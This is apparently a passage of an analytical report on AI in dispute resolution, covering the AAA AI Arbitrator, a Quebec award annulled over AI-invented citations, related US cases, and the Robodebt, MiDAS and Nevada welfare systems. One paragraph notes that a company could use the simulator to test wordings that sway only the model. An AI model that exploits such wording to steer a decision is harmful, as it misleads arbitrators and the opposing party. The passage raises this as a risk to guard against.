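Consent is the main safeguard, and the association has strengthened it. The American Arbitration Association's original *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) started the timetable for submissions once the respondent's deadline had passed, apparently even if the respondent hadn't replied. The February 2026 version starts it only after the respondent agrees. A café owner who ignores a tiler's claim therefore shouldn't end up before the AI Arbitrator by default, although the tiler may be able to pursue it in an ordinary arbitration.

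Parties can also agree to the process in their contract, before any dispute arises. This is fair enough between two building firms, but consent is weaker when a large contractor puts the clause in its standard terms and a subcontractor must accept them to get work. The skater in the Court of Arbitration for Sport case had much the same choice.

Letting the parties correct the summaries improves on ordinary documents-only arbitration, in which a party may not discover until the award that the arbitrator missed an exhibit. The parties also have the strongest reason to check the summaries carefully.

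Human arbitrators don't normally share their notes or drafts, which is one reason to keep the AI's analysis and draft from the parties too. But the parties then can't correct a mistake in the reasoning before the award is issued. Suppose the AI concludes that "written" means a letter because another clause gives a postal address for notices. The owner might easily rebut this by pointing out that the address applies only to notices ending the contract. But the owner first sees the reasoning in the award, when the arbitrator can correct only minor slips. Giving both sides the analysis of the key issues and a few days to reply would catch some of these errors.

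Under the rules, the AI and the human arbitrator "will only consider the position, argument, and evidence" in the parties' submissions. Suppose a state statute on electronic records supports the owner's reading of "written", but the owner has no lawyer and has never heard of it. Taken literally, the rule prevents an arbitrator who knows the statute from using it. The rule keeps the process predictable and stops the system from bringing in law that neither side has seen, but it deprives people without lawyers of one of the main benefits of having an expert decide.

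Losing parties have little recourse after an award because courts review awards only on narrow grounds. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Losing parties have nevertheless begun to challenge awards that they say AI helped to write. The association's rules for its AI arbitrator exclude liability for the association and the arbitrator, as its ordinary rules do for arbitrators, according to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026).

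The parties also promise not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify, so a losing party cannot easily find out whether the arbitrator opened the exhibits or changed the draft. A Garfield client who gets bad advice can at least claim against the firm.

### Savings without a published award

The association has given inconsistent figures for the time the service saves. Its website says that "early results" show cases finishing 20 to 25 per cent faster. Bloomberg Government reports that, according to the association, the AI Arbitrator can reduce the time from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 50 per cent at the low end of the range and 40 per cent at the high end. Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports a third estimate from the association, of 20 to 35 per cent less time and 30 to 50 per cent less cost.

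Akin's account explains most of the discrepancy. The 20 to 25 per cent figure came from trials of the system, whereas 30–45 days was a projection for real cases. Neither figure is based on completed arbitrations, because the service had not issued any awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

The projection also looks optimistic beside the rules. If each side uses all its time, the response, three rounds of submissions and the award take

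10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 45 business days,

or about 63 calendar days, before adding the time for the parties to comment on the summaries. A counterclaim can add another ten business days. The service can finish in 30–45 days only if the parties file early. A faster draft does nothing to shorten the weeks in which people collect their invoices and photographs.

The website gives the cost saving as 35 to 45 per cent in one place and 35 per cent or more in another. A full arbitration with a hearing is probably the wrong comparison, because a single arbitrator typically handled these small disputes for a fixed fee already, as Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025) point out in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*. Even after the saving, the $2,500 fee is more than half of the tiler's $4,800. The award can make the loser pay the costs, but the tiler has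 to pay the fee first. A counterclaim costs another $2,500, so the café owner would do better to raise the $1,500 of defects as a defence. At this price, the service suits disputes over tens of thousands of dollars much better than typical small claims.

Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the need for both sides to agree. Once a dispute has started, the party that expects to pay usually gains from delay and has no reason to choose a faster process. Agreeing in the original contract avoids this problem because neither side yet knows who will owe money, but disputes under such contracts take time to arise. No report of a first award seems to have appeared since March. In December 2026 the association's page on the service listed five prizes and a nomination, but did not give the number of cases or arbitral awards.

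In March 2026 the association also launched the Resolution Simulator, which it presents as a planning tool. One party submits its side of a construction dispute and gets a simulated, non-binding decision. According to the American Arbitration Association (2026), the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel reports that the association hopes the simulator will make parties less sceptical. It might, but a decision based on one side's papers could easily be too encouraging, because some models readily change their answer when given only one argument. A company with many similar disputes could also use the simulator to compare different wordings before filing. A human arbitrator who read the original documents would be a good defence against wording that influences only the model.

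### Whether the arbitrator will catch mistakes

HSF Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025) says the value of human review depends on how actively arbitrators examine the underlying material for themselves. *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 post on the American Arbitration Association's site, acknowledges that cynics expect arbitrators to rubber-stamp the drafts. Its writer prefers to believe that arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" because they are taking part in an important experiment. That is plausible for the first few cases, but less so after a long run of good drafts.

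Experiments in other fields give reason for concern. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a simulated flight task in which people monitored instruments, either on their own or with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. The first error would correspond to an arbitrator overlooking an issue that is missing from the AI's analysis, and the second to an arbitrator accepting the AI's wrong reading of "written".

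Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent. The effect may well be smaller in arbitration, because an arbitrator has days to think, must sign the reasons for the decision and can check the contract. No published experiment seems to have tested the association's arbitrators for this bias.

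The arrangement also creates a conflict between saving the arbitrator's time and checking the AI's work. Feiner says an arbitrator in an ordinary case might start by reading hundreds of pages, while one using the AI system gets organised summaries with the parties' comments. Much of the time saved presumably comes from reading less. An arbitrator who reads only the summaries can check whether the award follows from them, but not whether they are complete. The parties' corrections partly address this problem, but they do not cover the analysis of the issues, which the parties never see.

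The timetable adds to the pressure, because the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The arbitrator apparently has to edit the issues, comment on the analysis and revise the draft in that time. That is plenty of time for a dispute involving the tiler's contract and a few messages, but it is tight for one over a delayed building with several hundred exhibits.

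The association told Feiner that its arbitrators are about as likely to disagree with the AI Arbitrator as with one another. This is encouraging if the arbitrators decided the cases before seeing the AI's answer, but if they saw its draft first, their agreement may be partly due to the draft's influence, which would make the system look better than it is.

Counting how often arbitrators change a draft would not settle the matter either. Let e be the share of drafts with the wrong result and r the share of those that the arbitrator corrects. Arbitrators then change a share er of the drafts, and wrong awards reach the parties in a share

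e(1 − r).

Arbitrators would change 5 per cent of drafts if 5 per cent were wrong and they caught them all, or if 10 per cent were wrong and they caught half. In the first case no wrong award gets through, while in the second one award in 20 is wrong. The association could tell the two cases apart by giving arbitrators practice files with deliberate errors in the draft and measuring r directly. Having arbitrators decide a sample of real cases before they see the draft, as in an audit for manipulation, would also help, but it would use up some of the saving.

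### Being heard by a machine

Parties may care about a fair procedure as well as a correct result. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of hypothetical cases before human and AI judges. People rated the human proceedings as fairer, but Feiner reports that they thought it fairer to be allowed to speak before an AI judge than to have no chance to speak. A hearing and an understandable decision both narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges.

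In the experiments, people's preference for human judges seemed to depend more on doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than on doubts about whether a party could express its views. If so, letting parties correct the summaries solves only part of the problem. Parties can see that the system registered their arguments, but they can't see the analysis that would show how thoroughly it weighed them.

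Bridget McCormack, who led the association when it built the system, told Feiner that parties like how the tool makes them feel heard. This fits the experiments, but her remark appeared in January 2026, before the service had issued any award, so none of those parties had lost a case through it. Acceptance matters most among losing parties, who may react differently when they learn that an AI wrote the first draft of the decision against them.

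The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it more than those who do not. Experience may build trust, as the title suggests, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. The survey covers professionals rather than the people whose disputes they decide. Greater trust isn't necessarily good, either, because an arbitrator who trusts the AI's drafts more than they deserve will check them less.

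### The case for trying it

McCormack's main argument is about access to legal help. She told Feiner that most small and medium-sized businesses in the United States cannot afford it, and that a single dispute can ruin them. She also thinks that a system that "shows its work" and addresses every issue could avoid most of the mistakes human judges make. This second argument would be stronger if the parties could see the system's analysis, which now goes to the arbitrator. The parties get only the reasons in the final award.

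The American Arbitration Association defends the service in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (June 2026) and accepts that "speed alone is not the measure of success". It contrasts the service, which has a defined process, party feedback and a responsible human arbitrator, with unguided AI that has invented citations and made confident errors. The contrast is fair. Some arbitrators will probably use chatbots anyway, and the parties are better off if they know AI is involved and have agreed to it.

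Quinn Emanuel reports that many in the field doubt that a system can replace human judgement about relevance, credibility and justice. Restricting the service to documents-only cases answers part of this objection, but such cases can still depend on who is telling the truth. Suppose the tiler states in writing that the owner agreed by phone to send complaints by post, and the owner denies it in writing. The arbitrator has to decide whom to believe without hearing either of them testify. The association can remove a case that does not suit the platform, and this one should probably go to a hearing. But someone has to notice the problem first, and a summary that lists it under "disputed facts" could make it look like an ordinary issue.

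The May post's argument is the most modest, that the only way to find out whether AI can decide simple disputes is to try. Trying seems reasonable with informed consent and a human signature, but it will answer the question only if someone measures the results. The association keeps its cases confidential, and Akin is still waiting for more reliable data on the perceived quality of awards. With the parties' permission, the association could send some files to a second arbitrator who works without the AI, and have experts compare the two awards without knowing which one involved the AI. It could do the same now with past cases that it kept out of the system's training.

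The writer of the May post hopes that success in arbitration will lead to similar systems in the courts. McCormack is also turning to the courts. The association announced that she would step down on 2 October 2026, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reports that the legal technology company Clio has hired her to run its judiciary business. Results from the AI Arbitrator would need to be applied to courts with care, because two businesses that both choose a quick decision on documents probably have a clearer dispute, and more goodwill, than a debt buyer and a defendant who never chose to be in court.

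## The Quebec award annulled because AI supplied the reasoning

In April 2026, a judge annulled a Quebec arbitration award after the losing side found that the authorities cited in it did not exist and argued that the arbitrator had handed the work to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. Businesses that choose the AI Arbitrator, by contrast, know that a model will draft their award.

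### A missed deadline and five invented sources

The Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerns Centre de Santé Osman, which provides care for adults on behalf of a public health authority in Montreal. Osman claimed about C$1,225,000 for August 2019 to July 2022, when it had beds available but no residents. The authority refused to pay.

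A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, an association of care providers, gave Osman 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021, so by the authority's count the deadline was 1 February 2022. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024.

The case went to Michel Jeanniot, one of ten arbitrators listed in the agreement. After a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim on 8 August 2025 because the notice was late. He did not decide whether the authority owed Osman money.

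The claimants had argued that the deadline was unlawful. Quebec's Civil Code gives people three years to sue over a broken contract and forbids them to agree on a different limitation period. Jeanniot answered that a negotiated deadline of this kind is not a limitation period. In support he cited a law professor's article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers he gave for the court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. The nearest match to the arbitral award was a real decision about a 30-day limit, but that limit came from the Labour Code, not from a contract. Jeanniot's own award mentioned other case law only where he summarised the parties' arguments.

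### Why the first challenge failed

In Quebec too, a court may not reopen the merits of an award, even one that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". It can annul the award only on listed grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, a failure to follow the arbitral procedure, or a result contrary to public policy.

The claimants first argued that the award violated public policy, because parties cannot contract out of the ban on private limitation periods. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. A court does not annul an award because the arbitrator misinterpreted a rule, even a mandatory one, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. This result did not conflict with them. In 2012 Quebec's Court of Appeal had enforced a contract that required a builder to give notice of a claim within 120 days. The court reasoned that giving notice is a condition for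 having a right to sue, so the requirement does not shorten the time for suing.

A real precedent therefore supported Jeanniot's result, though not all of his reasoning. He had called the clause a forfeiture, but under Quebec law only legislation can create one.

### Why the second challenge succeeded

The court had no power to correct mistakes about the law, and citing a case that does not exist is, on its face, just a bad mistake of that kind. But the citations were also evidence of how Jeanniot had produced the award, which brought the case under a different ground, that the arbitrator had not followed the procedure.

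Neither the agreement nor the Code had a rule about AI, so Sheehan had to derive one. Sheehan concluded that an arbitrator may use assistants and research tools but may not delegate the decision or the responsibility for writing it, for four reasons. First, parties pick an arbitrator for that person's expertise and judgement, and may expect that person to decide. Second, they are entitled to reasons, and an arbitrator who tries to write them sometimes discovers that a first impression was wrong. Third, arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, so that the award reflects their opinion alone. Fourth, people will stop using arbitration if they cannot trust it.

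Before annulling an award for a breach of procedure, the court considers how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Here the invented sources were the only legal support for Jeanniot's analysis. Sheehan found that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the outcome, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. A court might decline to annul an award that has a bad citation on a minor point or that involved only slight use of AI.

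### Delegation or unchecked citations

Commentators explain what went wrong differently, but their readings are compatible. Gowling WLG says the arbitrator went beyond using AI as an aid and fully delegated to it. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* emphasises that the parties had agreed that Jeanniot would decide and did not get that. Annulment under the Code required a departure from the agreed procedure, and Sheehan found that the delegation was such a departure.

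The two readings lead to different results when the parties consent to AI. If delegation is wrong in itself, consent may not cure it, and French law, for example, requires an arbitrator to be a natural person. If the wrong is departing from the chosen procedure, parties are free to choose an AI decider, and Arbitration Matters expects that they would then have very little room to challenge the award. The second reading fits Sheehan's reasoning better, since much of that reasoning starts from what the parties agreed. It would also help users of the AI Arbitrator in one respect, because an arbitrator who signed without the promised review would be breaking the agreed procedure.

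Jeanniot's own account makes the case harder to judge. According to Mayer Brown, he told Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he decided the case himself and delegated only the supporting citations.

The evidence in the judgment cannot easily rule this out. For two rival explanations A and B and a piece of evidence E,

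odds after E = odds before E × P(E | A) / P(E | B).

If there was initially a 20 per cent chance that an arbitrator had used AI, and five invented sources are 100 times as likely with AI as without it, finding them raises the odds from 1:4 to 25:1, or about 96 per cent. That easily meets the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a fact be more likely than not. But the invented sources barely help to establish whether AI wrote the reasoning or only added the citations afterwards, because they are about equally likely in either case. The complete absence of real authorities somewhat favours the first explanation, since a lawyer who had worked through the question would probably have cited at least one. Sheehan called delegation the inevitable conclusion, which is stronger than the citations justify.

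The annulment can rest on a narrower basis, the failure to verify an AI's reasoning. *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (Ziegler and Cyr, 2026) lists this failure as a material breach alongside delegation. Jeanniot admits that he did not check the sources, so this basis does not require inferring who produced the reasoning.

If Jeanniot had already decided, the effect on the outcome is less certain, because a check might only have led him to replace the invented cases with the real one from 2012. Sheehan reasoned that a party could reasonably believe a closer check would have made Jeanniot reconsider, and so found a probable effect on the result. That test is fairly generous to the challenger. In England, Mayer Brown explains, the challenger must show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion. Osman would have had an argument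 there too, because another arbitrator had apparently decided the same issue differently.

### Sound reasoning that nobody examined

Suppose the tiler and the customer send their £4,800 dispute to an arbitrator, who pastes the file into a chatbot. The chatbot replies that "written notice" means a letter, cites three real cases accurately and awards the tiler the full price. The arbitrator signs the award without thinking about it.

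This is plainly delegation, and a worse breach than Jeanniot's if his account is true. Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co* argues that arbitrators who adopt content without assessing it independently give up their authority to decide. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* seems to set a lower standard, suggesting that the Quebec award would have survived if the arbitrator had verified that the authorities were authentic. Gleiss Lutz's view is better, because confirming that three cases exist would not make the chatbot's opinion the arbitrator's own.

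Whether a court would annul the tiler's award depends on how the breach affected the outcome. An arbitrator who had considered the word "written" could easily have accepted the text message and awarded £3,300, so the breach may well have cost the customer £1,500. If the customer had complained on day 15 and no consumer law applied, almost any arbitrator would have awarded £4,800, and a court could reasonably leave the award alone. Sheehan did not have to decide whether a total failure to deliberate is serious enough by itself to justify annulment.

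The customer's larger difficulty would be finding out that AI had supplied the reasoning. Invented cases are easy to expose, and Sheehan needed no expert witness because anyone could check the references. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell without such obvious signs. The best evidence would be the arbitrator's chat history and drafts, but the parties usually can't see them because deliberations are secret. That secrecy is also one of the reasons for the ban on delegation.

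### LaPaglia and the problem of proof

John LaPaglia, a video game customer in the United States, ran into these problems in a case against Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. He claimed that Valve had broken competition law and overcharged him by an estimated $3,266.72. The case was an ordinary arbitration administered by the American Arbitration Association. The human arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard it together with 22 similar claims and rejected all of LaPaglia's claims in January 2025.

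LaPaglia asked a federal court to set the award aside, partly because Saydah had allegedly outsourced the decision to AI. According to Esports Legal News (2025), Saydah issued the award two weeks after the final briefs, the day he was due to leave on holiday, and had allegedly boasted about using AI tools during a break in the proceedings. In the rest of his argument, quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), LaPaglia said the award contained facts that nobody had put in evidence, including a remark about horror elements on the gaming platform Roblox. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and its answer suggested an AI had.

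The blog calls the claim "iffy", partly because of that last step. If ChatGPT attributes 70 per cent of AI-written passages to AI, but also 50 per cent of human-written ones, then its attributing a passage to AI multiplies the odds that AI wrote it by only 1.4. That would raise a 20 per cent suspicion to about 26 per cent. The outside facts are better evidence that something went wrong, but Saydah could have found them on the internet or remembered them. Using them without letting the parties respond may be unfair, but it would not prove that a model made the decision.

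Valve replied that the only evidence was ChatGPT's opinion on one paragraph of a 27-page award. This leaves out the outside facts and the alleged boast. Valve also said that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer for submitting fabricated citations.

No court has ruled on any of this. In December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro of the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the request for lack of jurisdiction in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025). Federal courts can hear a dispute under state law between citizens of different states only if it involves more than $75,000. The award was for zero dollars, and LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages, even if tripled. His competition claims rested on federal law, but a court asked to annul an award may not base its jurisdiction on the original dispute. According to Valve, a state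 court in Washington had by then confirmed the award.

This makes the choice of court important for small claims. The College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (2026) reports a later Supreme Court decision, *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties*, under which a federal court that paused a lawsuit for arbitration can also review the award. Someone who goes straight to arbitration over a few thousand dollars will usually have to use a state court.

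### A judge who cannot be sued

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Nevada state judge Mari Parlade, alleging that she had relied entirely on AI to rule in his family court case. Judges have absolute immunity from such lawsuits unless they act outside their judicial role or clearly without jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a judicial act.

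In August 2026 the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case permanently. Berman (2026) explains the reasoning in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*. Judicial immunity depends on the kind of act, including whether it is a normal judicial function and whether it concerned a case before the judge. Issuing a ruling plainly qualifies, however the judge arrived at it, so better evidence would probably not have helped Phillips. Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that Navarro did not rule on whether such use would be lawful.

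Immunity protects the judge, but a higher court can still correct the ruling on appeal. When asked to annul the award, the Quebec court could act on Jeanniot's procedure but could not correct his legal errors. On appeal, by contrast, a decision with no legal error might stand despite a breach of procedure, as Sheehan noted without deciding the point. A litigant whose judge secretly used AI but got the law right could therefore have no remedy except a complaint to a disciplinary body.

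### Who answers for the decision

| Who | What the loser can seek | What the loser must show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrator | Annulment and a new arbitrator | A serious breach of procedure that probably affected the award | Secret deliberations |
| Judge | An appeal or a disciplinary complaint | A legal error, or misconduct | Immunity from damages |
| Arbitration institution | A court order to appoint someone else, as LaPaglia requested | Grounds to annul the award | Rules that exclude liability |
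| Software maker | Damages | A duty to the loser, and a loss caused by the output | The decider should have checked |

The software maker is the hardest party to hold liable. Osman had no contract with the company behind Jeanniot's tool, and the company could argue that a professional arbitrator had a duty to verify the results. Jeanniot, who says he relied on the service in good faith, might have a better claim than Osman, depending on the service's terms.

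Annulment also puts much of the burden on the party that won. The health authority lost an award through no fault of its own and must argue about the same deadline again. Sheehan ordered no damages against Jeanniot.

It would be cheaper to agree before the hearing on how AI may be used. Mayer Brown advises parties to set ground rules for AI early in each dispute, and arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used it. An arbitration body could go further and require arbitrators to preserve their prompts, the outputs and their drafts, and to show them only to a judge hearing a challenge. The tiler's customer could then prove that the arbitrator had signed a chatbot's decision without reading it, and neither party would see the deliberations.

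## Robodebt, MiDAS and Nevada's appeals tool

Osman could challenge its award because it had lawyers and more than a million dollars at stake. People who receive a wrong decision about a welfare payment usually have neither, and an automated government system can issue thousands of wrong decisions before a court reviews one. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system did this without language models, so their failures show which harms come from automation itself. Nevada has since begun using a language model to draft rulings in unemployment appeals.

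### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Under Australian law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depended on their earnings in that fortnight, which they had to report. The tax office held only totals for longer periods. Murphy explained the system's method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved a first settlement with the victims. The system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, it could treat the difference as undeclared income.

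Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A café worker earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefit. The café then has no shifts to offer but keeps the worker on its books. For the other 13 fortnights the worker truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$6,500 in benefits. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the whole year, which averages

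26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.

Someone who earned that much would be entitled to only

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$5,850 in total, although the worker owes nothing.

Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were a particular problem because the tax and academic years do not coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that".

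A simple metamorphic test would have exposed the fault. If a tester moves A$2,000 of the worker's pay from a fortnight without benefits to one with benefits, the correct entitlement must fall, but averaging produces the same entitlement as before because the annual total has not changed.

### Making recipients disprove the debt

When the computer found a discrepancy, it sent the person a letter with a deadline for confirming or correcting their income. If the person did not reply, or could not supply enough evidence, the system relied on the average. Anyone who claims a debt normally has to prove it, so this reversed the burden of proof. Murphy noted that people often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. The café worker would have to show that they earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, perhaps long after the café had closed.

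A default judgment also holds people liable for a debt because they didn't respond, but the tiler in the £4,800 claim at least has a contract and an invoice to start with. Robodebt often had no evidence of a debt beyond its own calculations.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them (88 per cent). The average claim was roughly A$4,100, about the size of an ordinary small claim. The government could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors. People told the court about severe anxiety and hardship, and one mother said that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand.

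Some recipients appealed and won. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government did not ask a court to settle whether averaging was lawful, and kept using it for another two and a half years, until it conceded in a test case that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

### What the Royal Commission found

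In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later uncovered thousands of documents. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Commission's account of how the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers inside the social services department warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, and the department advised that the plan would need a change in the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

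Some of the people who reviewed Robodebt before it started spotted its central error, but the document ministers had when they gave final approval in Cabinet did not mention it. The Commission concluded that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (Wilkie, 2023).

The government promised to refund what it had collected, and the 2021 settlement added A$112 million. After the Commission's report, former recipients argued that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. People who had money taken can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750 without proving any loss. Those who lost more can ask for an individual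 assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury.

The administrators expect to finish the individual payments by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Even this remedy depends on people answering a letter, because only those who registered by May 2026 can be paid, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### Fraud findings without a person

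Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, in late 2013. A state report said it was designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). MiDAS looked for discrepancies in people's records and could then find them guilty of fraud, which led to repayments and heavy fines.

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a 2019 federal appeals decision, summarises the claimants' allegations about the usual process. MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no answer came within ten days, it could automatically find fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire can establish.

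MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes documents that point to a major fault in importing data as the cause.

People who did hear of the accusation could not always answer it. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that poor notice caused people to miss the appeal deadline.

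MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state re-examined some of the cases that the computer had decided alone and found 93 per cent of them wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Staff had played some part in a second group of cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

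Staff involvement may have prevented some errors, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of case. Almost half of the findings that staff helped to make were still wrong, so having a human in the loop did not make them reliable. In 72 per cent of the second group's reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged pay from tax records. By May 2017, the two reviews had found at least 25,000 wrong accusations in total.

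The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. Two years later, it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### Who paid for MiDAS

In *Cahoo*, the federal appeals court allowed a due process claim to proceed against individual agency officials. It held that the right to notice and a hearing before the state takes someone's property was clearly established, so the officials could not claim immunity at that stage. The court took the allegations as true and did not decide whether the officials were liable.

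In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the agency for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

The *Cahoo* plaintiffs also sued companies that had helped build MiDAS, arguing that a private firm involved in a state's fraud decisions can itself violate due process. In 2018 a trial judge let part of that claim proceed, but no court appears to have ordered a vendor to pay. A claimant has to connect the loss to the vendor's own work, and the vendor can reply that the agency chose the rules and decided to run the system without staff. A public agency that buys such a system should therefore expect to be held solely responsible for it.

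### Nevada's plan to draft appeal rulings

Nevada's employment department turned to AI after the pandemic left it with more than 40,000 pending unemployment appeals. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the department had cut the backlog to under 5,000 by September 2024, but had just signed a $1 million contract with Google.

A human official called a referee still holds the hearing, where both sides give evidence. The model then reads the transcript and the documents, searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and drafts a ruling. The referee signs or revises the draft, and the department promised to investigate each time a referee disagreed with it. This procedure is much better than MiDAS's, because a person hears the claimant before the software produces anything.

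The contract required the tool to be 90 per cent accurate, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in the documents, which delayed its introduction. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, told The Nevada Independent in March 2026 that both faults had been fixed (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). By then the expected cost was $2.6 million.

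The strongest argument for the tool is that delay also harms people, since a correct ruling is little help to someone who has already lost their home. Amy Perez, a former federal unemployment official, told Gizmodo that the system could be worthwhile if it was at least as good as a human and referees had time to check it. Her standard is sensible, but the contract's 90 per cent figure does not show whether the tool meets it, because nobody has published the referees' error rate on the same cases.

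Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services objected that the tool saves much time only if the review is cursory. The department's figures partly support this. A draft takes about five minutes and the review another 10 to 30, or 15 to 35 in total. Writing a ruling without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool would save more than two hours on a three-hour ruling, but it would make a ten-minute ruling slower. A 75 per cent saving is possible only for rulings that take at least an hour without AI.

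*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an awards entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, nevertheless claimed a reduction of up to 75 per cent and faster decisions for citizens. Six months later, the Nevada Independent reported that the tool was still being tested and was due to start within weeks. The savings in the entry therefore probably came from trials, not from live appeals.

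Elizabeth Carmona, also of Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a court reviewing a referee's ruling cannot replace the referee's view of the facts with its own. If the model invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, the court may be unable to correct it. Automation bias makes referees more likely to sign such a ruling, and a referee with a queue of cases has little reason to check a draft against the transcript when it reads well.

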